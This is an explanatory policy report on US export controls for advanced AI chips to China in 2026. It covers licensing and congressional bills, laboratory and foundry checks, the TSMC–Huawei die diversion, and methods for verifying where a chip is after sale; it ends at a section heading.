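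The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan therefore have to travel through the United States, where importers pay a 25 per cent tariff on them, as Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains. BIS kept the presumption of denial for direct shipments from other countries and for shipments to Chinese companies' sites outside China. A Chinese company might get a licence for H200s in Shanghai but would probably not get one for the same chips at its data centre in Malaysia. BIS gave no reason for this in the rule, but one possible reason is that chips at a foreign site are harder to count against the cap.

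### Nearly 880,000 approvals and few deliveries

Reports about H200 sales in 2026 seem to conflict mostly because they describe different stages of the process. In January the government agreed to consider applications. By 11 May it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released on 19 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of those chips had shipped by May.

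Nvidia must have delivered some H200s after that, because it told investors in November that it had stopped selling them to China. It probably delivered few. Bloomberg's Eastland reports that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China. She also reports that it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October, so its trade with China has not stopped entirely. Deliveries fell short of approvals partly because the Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying.

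The approvals were large by the standards of earlier policy. If all 880,000 chips had been H200s, their combined TPP would have been about 14 billion, nearly 18 times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a country such as India over three years. If BIS approved them all under the January terms, the companies would have had to deliver at least 1.76 million of the same products to American users before they could ship them all.

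The records also cast some doubt on the screening of buyers. They show 150,000 chips approved for the internet company Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, which runs China's largest cloud-computing business. Lau and colleagues note that both are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Being on that list does not by itself bar a company from receiving exports or make it a military user under the January rule. But a New York Times investigation, which Lau and colleagues also cite, found that the two dozen or so approved buyers and server assemblers included companies with ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of the Chinese military.

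### From the GAIN AI Act to the AI Overwatch Act

The executive branch made all the decisions described so far, and it can change them without a vote in Congress. Many members of Congress want to put limits into law.

Their first serious attempt was the GAIN AI Act, which senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, sponsored in 2025. It would have made chip companies offer their advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reports that it passed the Senate in October 2025 but that negotiators later removed it from the annual defence bill amid White House opposition. Nvidia had also lobbied against it. The supply certifications in the January 2026 rule have a similar purpose, but they rely on the seller's own statement about its orders, and BIS can waive or rewrite them.

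Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025. An amendment then added an outright ban on the fastest chips. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported that Mast's committee approved the amended bill 42 to 2 on 21 January 2026. Banks and Warren introduced a Senate version in April.

The two fullest published texts both divide data-centre chips into two groups. They are that April bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), and the version Mast offered in June for the House defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

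"Covered" chips include everything under 3A090 and any data-centre chip with a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more. The bandwidth test brings in the H20. BIS could license covered chips for Chinese companies only if it sent Congress the application and the proposed licence at least 30 days in advance. It would also have to certify, among other things, that the buyer would not support China's military or intelligence services.

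BIS would have to refuse every application for "restricted" chips. A covered chip is restricted if it has a TPP of at least 21,000, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 21. If its maker first marketed it after 1 January 2026, it is restricted at much lower levels, starting with a TPP of 4,800 whatever its density.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | BIS policy for China since January 2026 | AI Overwatch texts of April and June 2026 |
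| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Outside 3A090, but needs a licence under the 2025 letter | Licence possible after notice to Congress |
| H200 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review | Licence possible after notice to Congress |
| B200 | 36,000 | about 22 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial | Ban |
| A new data-centre chip in 2027 | 5,000 | any | any | Presumption of denial | Ban |

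The density limit of 21 lies between the densities of the H200 and the B200. It seems aimed at a chip with only one of the B200's two dies, which would have a TPP of about 18,000, below the main limit. Such a chip would still be banned because its density of about 22 is just above the density limit.

Under the date test, Nvidia could apply to sell the H200 but not a new chip with a third of its speed, as the last row of the table shows. The test would end redesigns for the Chinese market. Legal sales would also shrink as Nvidia stops making its older chips, even without another vote in Congress.

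Both texts would cancel all existing licences for covered chips, including whatever remains of the 880,000 approvals. BIS would then have to reject new applications until two weeks after the government sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. Neither text sets a deadline for the strategy, but an administration that wanted to resume sales would have good reason to finish it quickly.

The bill would let American cloud companies that qualified as trusted install covered chips in most countries outside China's group without a licence. They would have to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, and owners from countries of concern could hold no more than 10 per cent of each company.

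Mast's version provides for a joint resolution to block a sale during the 30 days, while the Senate bill has no such clause. A joint resolution needs the president's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override him, and a president whose own officials had approved a sale would be unlikely to sign. Critics of Mast's bill therefore exaggerated when they said it would give Congress a veto over chip exports. The main practical effect would be delay and publicity. Congress would have learned of the Tencent and Alibaba approvals before BIS granted them, not months later.

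### The defence bill and the length of the ban

Supporters again chose the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Senator Jim Banks' office announced on 14 July, in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), that the Senate's version included the measure. The same day, the Senate failed to open debate on its bill. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported, and negotiators from the two chambers then had to agree on a common text.

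The chip measures gained support in November, amid scrutiny of Nvidia's relationship with Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that American officials suspected of diverting chips to China. The White House, which had helped defeat the GAIN AI Act, took part in the drafting. Mast said it had added provisions on Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. The White House's involvement was not an endorsement, but Trump has repeatedly said that China should not have Blackwell chips, and the bill would make that position law without ruling out H200 sales.

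On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include AI Overwatch in the final defence bill, along with separate bills on chip tracking and chipmaking equipment. Eastland's sources said his was the last approval needed from congressional leaders. The leaders had not yet published the text. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, and the president has to sign it, before AI Overwatch becomes law.

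Reports differ on how long its ban would last. Lau and colleagues call it permanent, while Eastland writes that it would block chips of Blackwell's standard for at least 18 months. The earlier texts suggest how both could be right. In the April and June versions, the ban has no end date, but BIS could start to change the technical limits 24 months after Congress receives the AI strategy, if a majority of the interagency committee on export policy agreed and the change did not harm national security. PolicyRisk's *AI OVERWATCH Act*, a summary of an earlier version, puts the waiting period in the same clause at 18 months. The negotiators may have gone back to the shorter period, though only the final text can confirm this. If they did, the ban would be permanent, but officials could eventually raise the TPP limit from 21,000 to, say, 40,000, which would make the B200 eligible for a licence.

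### The argument over selling older chips

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that American companies need to compete in China. Most AI developers, including Chinese ones, write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting much of that work. The argument is that few will do this if they can buy Nvidia's chips. Huawei then earns less, hears about faults from fewer users, and orders fewer wafers from SMIC, which needs volume to improve its yields. On this view, the United States can hold back China's chip industry by selling it older chips that American developers have already replaced.

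The argument for selling H200s to China depends on American chips replacing Chinese ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that Chinese companies want two million AI chips in a year and Chinese factories can make 800,000 of equal quality. If Nvidia sells them another 500,000, they will use all 1.3 million, and Huawei will lose no orders. Imports would displace Chinese chips only once the combined supply exceeded demand. As long as Chinese companies are short of chips, selling them H200s adds to China's computing power immediately, while any benefit from their dependence on CUDA comes later, if at all.

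Sales of earlier models give little support to the hope that access to American chips will keep China dependent on them. Nvidia legally sold the A800, H800 and H20 in China for most of the period from late 2022 to early 2025, and the Chinese government kept funding a domestic chip industry throughout. The evidence is not conclusive, because that industry might have grown faster without those sales. The AI Overwatch texts would require a study of whether China would reduce its efforts if it had access to American chips, but Congress would be imposing the ban before it had the results.

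Nvidia's need for revenue is also a weaker argument than usual during a shortage, because the company can sell its output elsewhere, and wafers and memory used in chips for China are unavailable for other customers. Sponsors of the GAIN AI Act emphasized this point. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said that the most advanced chips should go to American companies, and Banks reminded him that Nvidia had spent millions lobbying against a bill to that effect.

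Mast objects to the sales mainly on military grounds. He compares AI chips to missiles, whose sale Congress already reviews, and argues that private Chinese buyers end up helping the armed forces. The comparison is imperfect, since most AI chips in China run ordinary commercial services. But sellers cannot reliably tell civilian uses from military ones, and Chinese law can require companies to assist the security services. One advantage of licensing is that chips sold this way, unlike smuggled ones, leave a record of the buyer and the site. This advantage is smaller if companies buy licensed chips in addition to smuggled ones.

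David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed Mast's bill in January because it would limit the president's freedom to bargain with China. Flexibility has some value because chips change quickly, and a limit that suits 2026 may block sales of obsolete products in 2029. But leaving policy entirely to the president makes it unpredictable. When H20 sales stopped and restarted in 2025, Nvidia and its customers could not plan even a few months ahead.

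For now, the case for denying China chips looks stronger, provided that Chinese buyers are short of them and TSMC's production lines stay full. If Chinese factories could meet domestic demand, an H200 sold in China would take an order away from Huawei, and Huang's argument would be much more persuasive.

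## How are chips tested and certified before they are shipped?

BIS leaves most of the checking before shipment to private companies. Before a licensed seller can send H200s or similar chips to China, an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. A foundry such as TSMC must determine whether a chip it makes to a customer's design is a controlled AI chip. Since 19 November 2026, foundries have had fewer ways to do this for Chinese customers, and TSMC has reportedly stopped some of those customers' orders.

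### The laboratory test

The test comes at the end of the licensing process. Under the January 2026 rule, an applicant must first give BIS the chip's TPP, total memory bandwidth, speed of links to other chips, amount of memory in the package and peak power consumption, and explain any change in these figures since the chip first went on sale. The applicant may promise to send the laboratory's certificate later, as long as BIS receives it before the chips leave the United States. BIS could therefore approve nearly 880,000 chips by May 2026 without a laboratory having tested any of them.

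The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the testing laboratory to be headquartered in the United States and to do the testing there. No company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country may control it. The laboratory may not own a stake in the exporter, the buyer or anyone else in the deal, and it may gain nothing from the export except its fee.

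The laboratory can test a representative sample from each batch instead of every chip, and the laboratory, not the exporter, picks the sample. It then certifies that the chips' total processing performance (TPP), memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity are no higher than the application states.

The exporter chooses the laboratory and presumably pays it. A laboratory that wants repeat business therefore has some reason to avoid findings the exporter would dislike, as an auditor does. BIS's main safeguard is its power to disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. An exporter whose laboratory is disqualified loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another, so exporters have a reason to avoid careless laboratories.

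### How to measure a theoretical maximum

The rule does not name a laboratory or set a test procedure, sample size or margin of error. This matters because BIS defines TPP by a chip's theoretical peak performance, which a laboratory cannot measure simply by timing the chip.

The H200, for example, has 528 units for matrix arithmetic, and each can perform 1,024 16-bit operations per clock cycle. At 1.83 billion cycles a second, that makes 989 trillion operations a second and a TPP of about 15,800. A real program performs fewer operations a second, because the units sometimes wait for data and the chip slows down when it gets hot. Suppose a chip has a TPP of 25,000 but the test program keeps its units busy only 80 per cent of the time. The laboratory would measure 20,000, and the chip would wrongly seem to meet the limit of 21,000.

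To avoid this mistake, a laboratory has to find out how many units are active and how fast the chip's clock can run, and use timed programs only as a check. MLPerf, the best-known public set of benchmarks for AI chips, doesn't provide a standard method for this, because it measures how quickly a system trains or runs particular models. Two laboratories could use different methods and both comply with the rule.

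The missing sample size is easier to assess. If a fraction *p* of the chips in a large shipment don't match their description, and the laboratory tests *n* chips at random, the probability that it finds at least one of them is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Testing a small sample of chips is a good way to detect a shipment in which many chips are faster than the licence allows, but it can easily miss a few. If 100 chips in a shipment of 10,000 are too fast, a laboratory that tests 50 has a 39 per cent chance of finding at least one, and it would have to test about 300 to raise that chance to 95 per cent. If half the shipment were too fast, ten tests would almost certainly be enough.

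A laboratory will probably learn little new from testing the H200, because American customers have used the chip since 2024 and anyone can compare one with Nvidia's published figures. Testing would matter more for a chip such as the H20, because officials would want to know whether a buyer could switch its disabled computing power back on. The January rule doesn't explicitly require laboratories to check that.

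No test of a chip can show who will use it, so BIS relies on the statements in the licence application for that information. BIS has said it will routinely confirm relevant parts of these statements, but the rule does not specify how.

### TSMC dies in Huawei's processors

US laboratories also play no part in checking chips that Chinese companies design and TSMC makes in Taiwan. In 2024 TSMC learned that a customer could easily mislead it.

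That October, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI chip, and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of American controls. The die matched one TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with links to Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency-mining machines. TSMC reported the discovery to the Commerce Department and stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei.

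In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cited government officials who put the number of dies at more than two million. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated nearly three million. Neither figure is an official finding, but even the lower one would be enough for a million of Huawei's later Ascend 910C chips, which contain two such dies each. A 910C performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so a million of them would have a combined TPP of about 12.5 billion. That is close to the 14 billion total for all the chips BIS had approved for China by May 2026, assuming they were H200s. Some dies will have failed during packaging, so Huawei's real total was probably lower.

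American law allows a penalty of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the investigation, though the government had not imposed a fine. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, along with 15 other companies in China and Singapore.

In November 2024, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain 7 nm chips to Chinese customers. Macao News' *China's tech firms brace for more restrictions* reported that TSMC gave customers only a few days' notice before halting supplies of graphics processors and AI accelerators. TSMC also planned to require some Chinese customers to get BIS approval before it accepted designs close to the performance limits, according to CNews, a Russian technology site relaying a Nikkei Asia report. TSMC did not restrict phone chips at that stage.

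### Why foundries could not rely on a chip's stated speed

In 2023, BIS told foundries to treat a design with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign, and to investigate before shipping it. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that this had not worked well enough because chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the performance thresholds, and the guidance did not help foundries check those.

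A foundry also can't easily work out a chip's speed. It receives a layout showing where billions of transistors and wires go, but not how fast the finished product will run. BIS noted that contracts may even forbid a foundry to analyse the design file for this purpose. If another company does the packaging, the foundry may never see the finished product. A customer could order dies just below the limit and have a packaging company combine several into a chip well above it.

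BIS therefore looked for facts that a customer could not lie about. A foundry knows which process it used, so it can check the node at once. It can also work out the transistor count with the packaging company's help.

### The foundry due diligence rule of January 2025

Since 31 January 2025, a BIS rule has required foundries to presume that any logic chip (a processor, as opposed to memory) made at the 16/14 nm node or below is a data-centre chip under 3A090.a. A customer's assurance to the contrary overcomes this presumption only if BIS has reason to trust the customer.

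BIS trusts *approved* designers most. To be approved, a company applies to BIS, and a committee of officials decides whether it poses a low risk of diversion. A foundry may accept an approved designer's own statement that a chip is not controlled. The list of approved designers includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and the Taiwanese companies MediaTek and Realtek, but no firm from mainland China, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026).

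*Authorised* designers don't yet have that approval. Mondaq describes them as companies headquartered in Taiwan or a close American ally, with no parent in a country of concern. They need extra vetting, and CustomsMobile's *Authorized Integrated Circuit Designer Know Your Customer (KYC) Vetting Form* reproduces the questionnaire. ArentFox Schiff notes that BIS also receives quarterly reports about them.

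BIS meant authorised status to be temporary. After 31 December 2026, a company can keep it for only 180 days from when it applies for approval. The cut-off was originally 13 April 2026, but a notice in the Federal Register postponed it. Smaller designers in allied countries may then depend on how quickly BIS handles their applications.

For other designers, a foundry could still overcome the presumption by showing that the finished package had fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. If TSMC packaged the chip outside China, it could confirm the transistor count itself. If it sent the dies elsewhere for packaging, a packaging company on another BIS list had to confirm the count.

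Nobody has to count transistors one by one. A foundry can estimate the number as

transistor count = transistors per square millimetre × die area

TSMC's 7 nm process fits roughly 91 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a die of about 330 square millimetres reaches the limit of 30 billion transistors. The 16 nm process fits only about 29 million, so even a die at the reticle limit of 858 square millimetres would have only about 25 billion. A 16 nm product could therefore exceed 30 billion only by combining several dies, which is why BIS wanted the packaging company's confirmation.

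The transistor count was still a rough test. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip, has a TPP of 4,992 and an area of 826 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of 6.0. A die with the same performance density but an area of only 330 square millimetres would have a TPP of about 2,000, enough to put it in 3A090.a even though its transistor count is right at the limit. Shipping such a chip to China would still have required a licence if the presumption had been overcome, but a foundry that relied on the count might not have noticed that.

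### What BIS removed in November 2026

Under the rule of 19 November 2026, foundries and packaging companies can no longer use the transistor test for designers located in China or in many other countries that already faced licence requirements, according to the National Law Review. The same restriction applies to designers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also applies to designers elsewhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in any of these countries.

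| Designer | How a foundry could clear a 16/14 nm or smaller chip from January 2025 | Since 19 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved by BIS, such as Apple or MediaTek | Designer's own statement | Designer's own statement |
| Authorised, in Taiwan or a close American ally | Designer's own statement, with extra vetting and reports | Designer's own statement, with extra vetting and reports |
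| Neither, and based in or owned from China or another affected country | Transistor count | Licence generally needed |
| Neither, and based elsewhere with no parent in an affected country | Transistor count | Transistor count |

BIS also added a licence requirement for advanced chips that fall under 3A090.a and whose designer is neither approved nor authorised. The requirement applies wherever the chips are shipped, so a Chinese-owned company in Europe can't avoid it by asking TSMC to deliver its chips to a warehouse in Germany.

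BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies the rule by the government's need to oversee companies that use advanced factories in third countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a Chinese company that could not buy AI chips could rent them abroad, obtain diverted ones, or design its own and have a foreign foundry make them. The rule is meant to restrict all three.

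*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes confirmation by an approved packaging company as a fast track for orders from designers in third countries. BIS cut back the fast track to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips through shell companies. The Korean industry now fears that Samsung's foundry and local packaging firms will lose business.

Some designers with no connection to China will also be affected. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that companies with headquarters in Israel can't qualify as authorised. An Israeli company with an advanced chip in production faces immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved it.

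### How TSMC applied the new rule

On 20 November two people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that TSMC had halted affected orders at 16 nm and below for customers without an American licence. TSMC was generally limiting affected Chinese designers to its 28 nm and 40 nm processes, and even on those it would not accept chips that used high-bandwidth memory or needed advanced packaging.

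These limits go somewhat further than the presumption, which doesn't cover 28 nm chips. TSMC may have worried that a customer could combine many simple dies into something powerful. It could also be being cautious after Sophgo, since refusing a few old-node orders costs it much less than another investigation would.

TSMC is also looking more closely at where customers operate, who their parent companies and major shareholders are, which companies package their chips and how the goods travel. The checks cover orders placed through subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-East Asia. These checks are more useful than a technical test for detecting a front company, because Sophgo's dies could have been ordinary 7 nm products and still have been meant for Huawei.

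TSMC told Reuters only that it would comply with the applicable regulations and that it did not comment on market rumours. The Financial Times had reported a day earlier that TSMC and Samsung had suspended some shipments to Chinese customers, so the basic story doesn't depend on Reuters' two sources alone.

Reports of wider delays are less certain. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC was also holding shipments for designers outside China while it checked whether they complied. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) notes that TSMC had not confirmed this and that the coverage didn't say how many shipments were held or for how long. A pause would make sense even for customers that turn out to be unaffected, because TSMC has to establish where a designer is and who ultimately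 owns it.

A separate source told Reuters that some Chinese designers of AI chips had still been using TSMC's 7 nm process before 19 November, two years after the Commerce Department's letter. Reuters could not verify the arrangements. The account suggests that the November rule closed a route that companies were using, but it does not prove evasion, because the chips may have been legal products below the performance thresholds.

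### Phone and car chips

The main objection to the rule is that it covers far more than AI chips. A source told Nikkei Asia that the rule affected processors for phones, autonomous driving and other consumer electronics, and would delay shipments to many developers worldwide. Tom's Hardware adds that the 16 nm and 14 nm nodes are about ten years old and common in televisions and cars.

Foundries have had to apply this presumption to 16/14 nm chips since January 2025, so Tom's Hardware is wrong to describe it as new. In November, many designers lost the usual way of showing that their chips were harmless. Apple and MediaTek, which design the processors for a large share of the world's phones, can still give their own statements because they are approved.

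Chinese designers are in a much harder position. In 2025, for example, Xiaomi introduced a phone processor that TSMC makes on a 3 nm process. It has about 19 billion transistors, which is below the old limit of 30 billion. But no mainland company is on the approved list, so Xiaomi would now need a licence to have TSMC make such a chip, even though phone processors are not used to build AI data centres.

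The case for including a node as old as 16 nm is also weaker than it looks. Nvidia's V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, was made on a 12 nm process closely related to TSMC's 16 nm one. Its TPP is about 2,000 and its performance density about 2.5, which is too low for any of the thresholds in 3A090. Its die is already close to the reticle limit, so it could not be made much larger. Three such dies in one package would have a TPP of about 6,000 and be controlled. The danger at 16 nm therefore comes mainly from combining dies in one package, though a modern design could get somewhat more speed from the same area.

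BIS could have addressed that danger more narrowly, for instance by letting TSMC keep clearing small chips that it also packages, since TSMC then sees the finished product and knows how many dies it contains. The advantage of the broad rule is that it doesn't depend on a foundry's ability to interpret a design or detect a customer's deception. It also lets BIS decide which Chinese companies may use advanced foundries at all, which fits the agency's stated wish for oversight better than it fits a concern with AI chips alone.

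The rule's harm to ordinary products will depend largely on licensing. If BIS quickly approves phone and car chips, Chinese designers will face delays and paperwork. If it refuses them or leaves applications unanswered, the rule will amount to a general ban on advanced manufacturing for Chinese companies. The risk of a phone processor ending up in a data centre is a weak justification for such a ban. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still restore some of the exemptions.

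### Taiwan's own controls

TSMC checks its customers mainly because of American law. Until recently, Taiwan's own controls did little to restrict AI chips for China. In June 2025 Taiwan's trade authority added Huawei, SMIC and several of their subsidiaries to its list of restricted foreign entities, so Taiwanese companies now need government permission to export controlled high-technology goods to them.

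Like BIS's Entity List, a list of names would not have stopped TSMC from supplying Sophgo, which was on neither list at the time.

In October 2026, Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, told Bloomberg that the government planned to add advanced semiconductors and AI servers to its list of controlled goods, according to Asianet Newsable. The change would make it a crime under Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act to ship these goods to China without permission, which is not currently a crime under the act. Kung gave no date for the change.

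The plan would probably make little difference to TSMC, which already applies for American licences and has much to lose by ignoring them. It would matter more for small Taiwanese traders and server companies that have no American customers and little fear of BIS. They can currently break American export law without committing an equivalent offence in Taiwan. Under the new rules, Taiwanese prosecutors could bring charges for the export itself, and they can search warehouses in Taiwan much more easily than American officials can.

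## Can a chip's location and use be verified after it is sold?

An AI chip's maker can often tell roughly where the chip is if it is running and connected to a network. Finding out what the chip is computing, and for whom, is much harder, and the most ambitious proposals for doing so exist only as designs. BIS needs both kinds of information because its licences can depend on who uses a chip and for what, as well as where it is.

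*Location verification* means any method of confirming where a chip is after its sale. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, assess ten methods that BIS could introduce within about a year, some for checking places and others for checking users or uses. They rate the main ones as follows:

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tracing export documents | Relatively established | Low |
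| Inspecting a site in person | Established | High |
| Inspecting a site by video | Relatively established | Medium |
| Making the owner send in randomly chosen chips | Novel | High |
| Timing a signal to the chip | Novel | High |
| Comparing a customer's stated use with its business | Relatively established | Low |
| Auditing how much computing a cloud company provides | Novel | Medium |

The ratings are their own judgements, not test results.

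### Declarations and inspections

The simplest method is to ask the buyer where the chips are and compare the answer with invoices, shipping records and warehouse receipts. This catches careless sellers, but people can forge documents, and chips often pass from Nvidia through several companies, such as a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, before they reach the user. Under American law, Nvidia generally isn't responsible for a reseller's actions unless it knows that the reseller intends to divert the chips, but it isn't allowed to deliberately avoid finding out.

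Inspectors can visit the data centre and compare the serial numbers on the machines with the export records, but labels are weak evidence. American prosecutors alleged in 2026 that smugglers had shown inspectors dummy servers with copied serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend checking that the equipment works and, for stronger proof, verifying a powered-on chip's identity cryptographically.

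An inspection can show that chips are missing from their declared address, but not where they went. The International Atomic Energy Agency had a similar problem in Iraq, where it relied heavily on checking particular facilities and failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Visits are also expensive for an agency as small as BIS. Video inspections cost less, but software can now generate convincing fake footage, so the auditor has to ask staff to do something unplanned, such as open a particular rack.

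BIS could also tell an owner to send a few randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. If 5 per cent of a buyer's chips had left the country, the sampling formula used for laboratory tests gives 60 random requests about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one. The disruption would be small, because data centres already replace faulty chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which about 0.45 per cent needed replacing each year. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a substituted chip, and BIS would need a register of who owns which chip.

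### Signed reports from the chip

Each advanced AI chip contains its own secret cryptographic key. The chip can use this key to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip signed it, a process called *attestation*. Typically, a server sends a random number, and the chip returns it with a signed statement of its identity and the software that controls it. The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old answer.

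A signed report is much better evidence than a sticker, because a dummy server has no key to sign with. But it only shows that a particular chip is running somewhere. The chip's internet address hints at where, but not reliably. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 4,724 Nvidia graphics processors on addresses that appeared to be in China, including 32 advanced B300s. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* reports Lava's warning that traffic can pass through China while the hardware is elsewhere.

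A chip that stops reporting for a month may have been resold, but it may also be broken, in storage or on a network that its owner keeps offline for security. Even without knowing the cause, an inspector would know which site to visit first.

### How a timed signal limits the distance

Timing the chip's reply adds evidence about place. The method goes by several names, including delay-based and ping-based location verification. It works as follows.

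1. A trusted "landmark" server, whose position the verifier knows, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its own key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, roughly two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The signal has to go there and back, so the distance *d* can't be greater than

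d = 200 × T ÷ 2

where *T* is the round-trip time in milliseconds and *d* is in kilometres. A reply after 10 ms therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server.

The true distance is nearly always shorter because cables rarely run in a straight line, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to sign. If signing took 4 of the 10 ms, the signal travelled for only 6 ms and the chip is within 600 km. But the server can't subtract those 4 ms unless it knows the chip could not have signed faster. Slow signing makes the test less useful, since every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit.

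Suppose a company in Singapore buys AI chips, and BIS wants to know whether they have gone to Shenzhen in southern China, about 2,600 km away. A signal needs at least 26 ms to travel from Singapore to Shenzhen and back. With a landmark server in Singapore, the results would mean the following:

| Reply time | Greatest possible distance | Places ruled out | Places still possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
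| 2 ms | 200 km | China, Kuala Lumpur | Singapore, the neighbouring Malaysian city of Johor Bahru |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | China | Singapore, mainland Malaysia, Jakarta |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | Beijing | Singapore, Shenzhen |

A reply within 10 ms shows that the chip is within 1,000 km of the Singapore server and therefore not in any Chinese city, which is what matters most to BIS. It doesn't prove that the chip is in Singapore. Even a much faster reply could come from Johor Bahru, in Malaysia, because the signal takes only a fraction of a millisecond longer to get there, and ordinary variation in network speed can easily hide that difference. A second server can help distinguish places farther apart. If the chip also replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 1 ms, it is within 100 km of that city and therefore in Malaysia.

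The 30 ms reply is weak evidence of where the chip is, because it could come from a chip in Shenzhen or from one in Singapore with a slow or indirect connection. A quick reply can clear a chip of suspicion, but a slow one is only a reason to investigate further. Honest owners with poor connections would sometimes face unnecessary inspections.

The method works less well near the Chinese border. Guangzhou is about 800 km from Hanoi, so a chip that replies to a server in Hanoi in 10 ms could be in either city. A chip in Hanoi would have to reply in about 1 ms to show that it is not in China, which requires a nearby server and a very good connection.

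El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) compares chip tracking to Apple's Find My, which shows a lost phone on a map. A timed signal gives much less detail, because it shows only that a chip is within a certain distance of a server. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, accepts that the method is far less precise than satellite positioning but argues that it is harder to falsify. That tradeoff is usually worthwhile for rules that depend on which country a chip is in.

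### Where the timed check fails

The calculation assumes that the chip's key has stayed secret and that nobody has interfered with the servers or the connection. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that capable smugglers could mislead the system, which is somewhat at odds with their "high" rating. They suggest registering each chip at a specific site and placing more servers near countries with a high risk of diversion. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the method, also concedes that software checks are weaker than tamper-proof hardware. It argues that the checks would still deter smugglers, especially those trying to equip a large data centre, who would have to falsify the location of thousands of chips.

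To address the problem of stolen keys, Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, identify chips by small physical differences between them instead of by a stored key. In the best case their method recognised every chip correctly, but the tests were small. A location check based on quantum physics could also make it harder for accomplices to answer on the chip's behalf. Physicists at the American standards institute NIST tested such a check between two stations 195 metres apart, according to Help Net Security's *Quantum position verification could lock remote hackers out, NIST shows* (2026). One of the physicists expected practical use to be more than a decade away, and the experiment did not involve AI chips.

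Even a perfect timed check would work only after a chip was installed and connected, so it would initially miss diversion during shipping. If a registered chip never came online at its approved site, the check would reveal its absence. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that American investigators secretly put tracking devices in selected shipments they considered high-risk.

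### Signals or inspections: the cost

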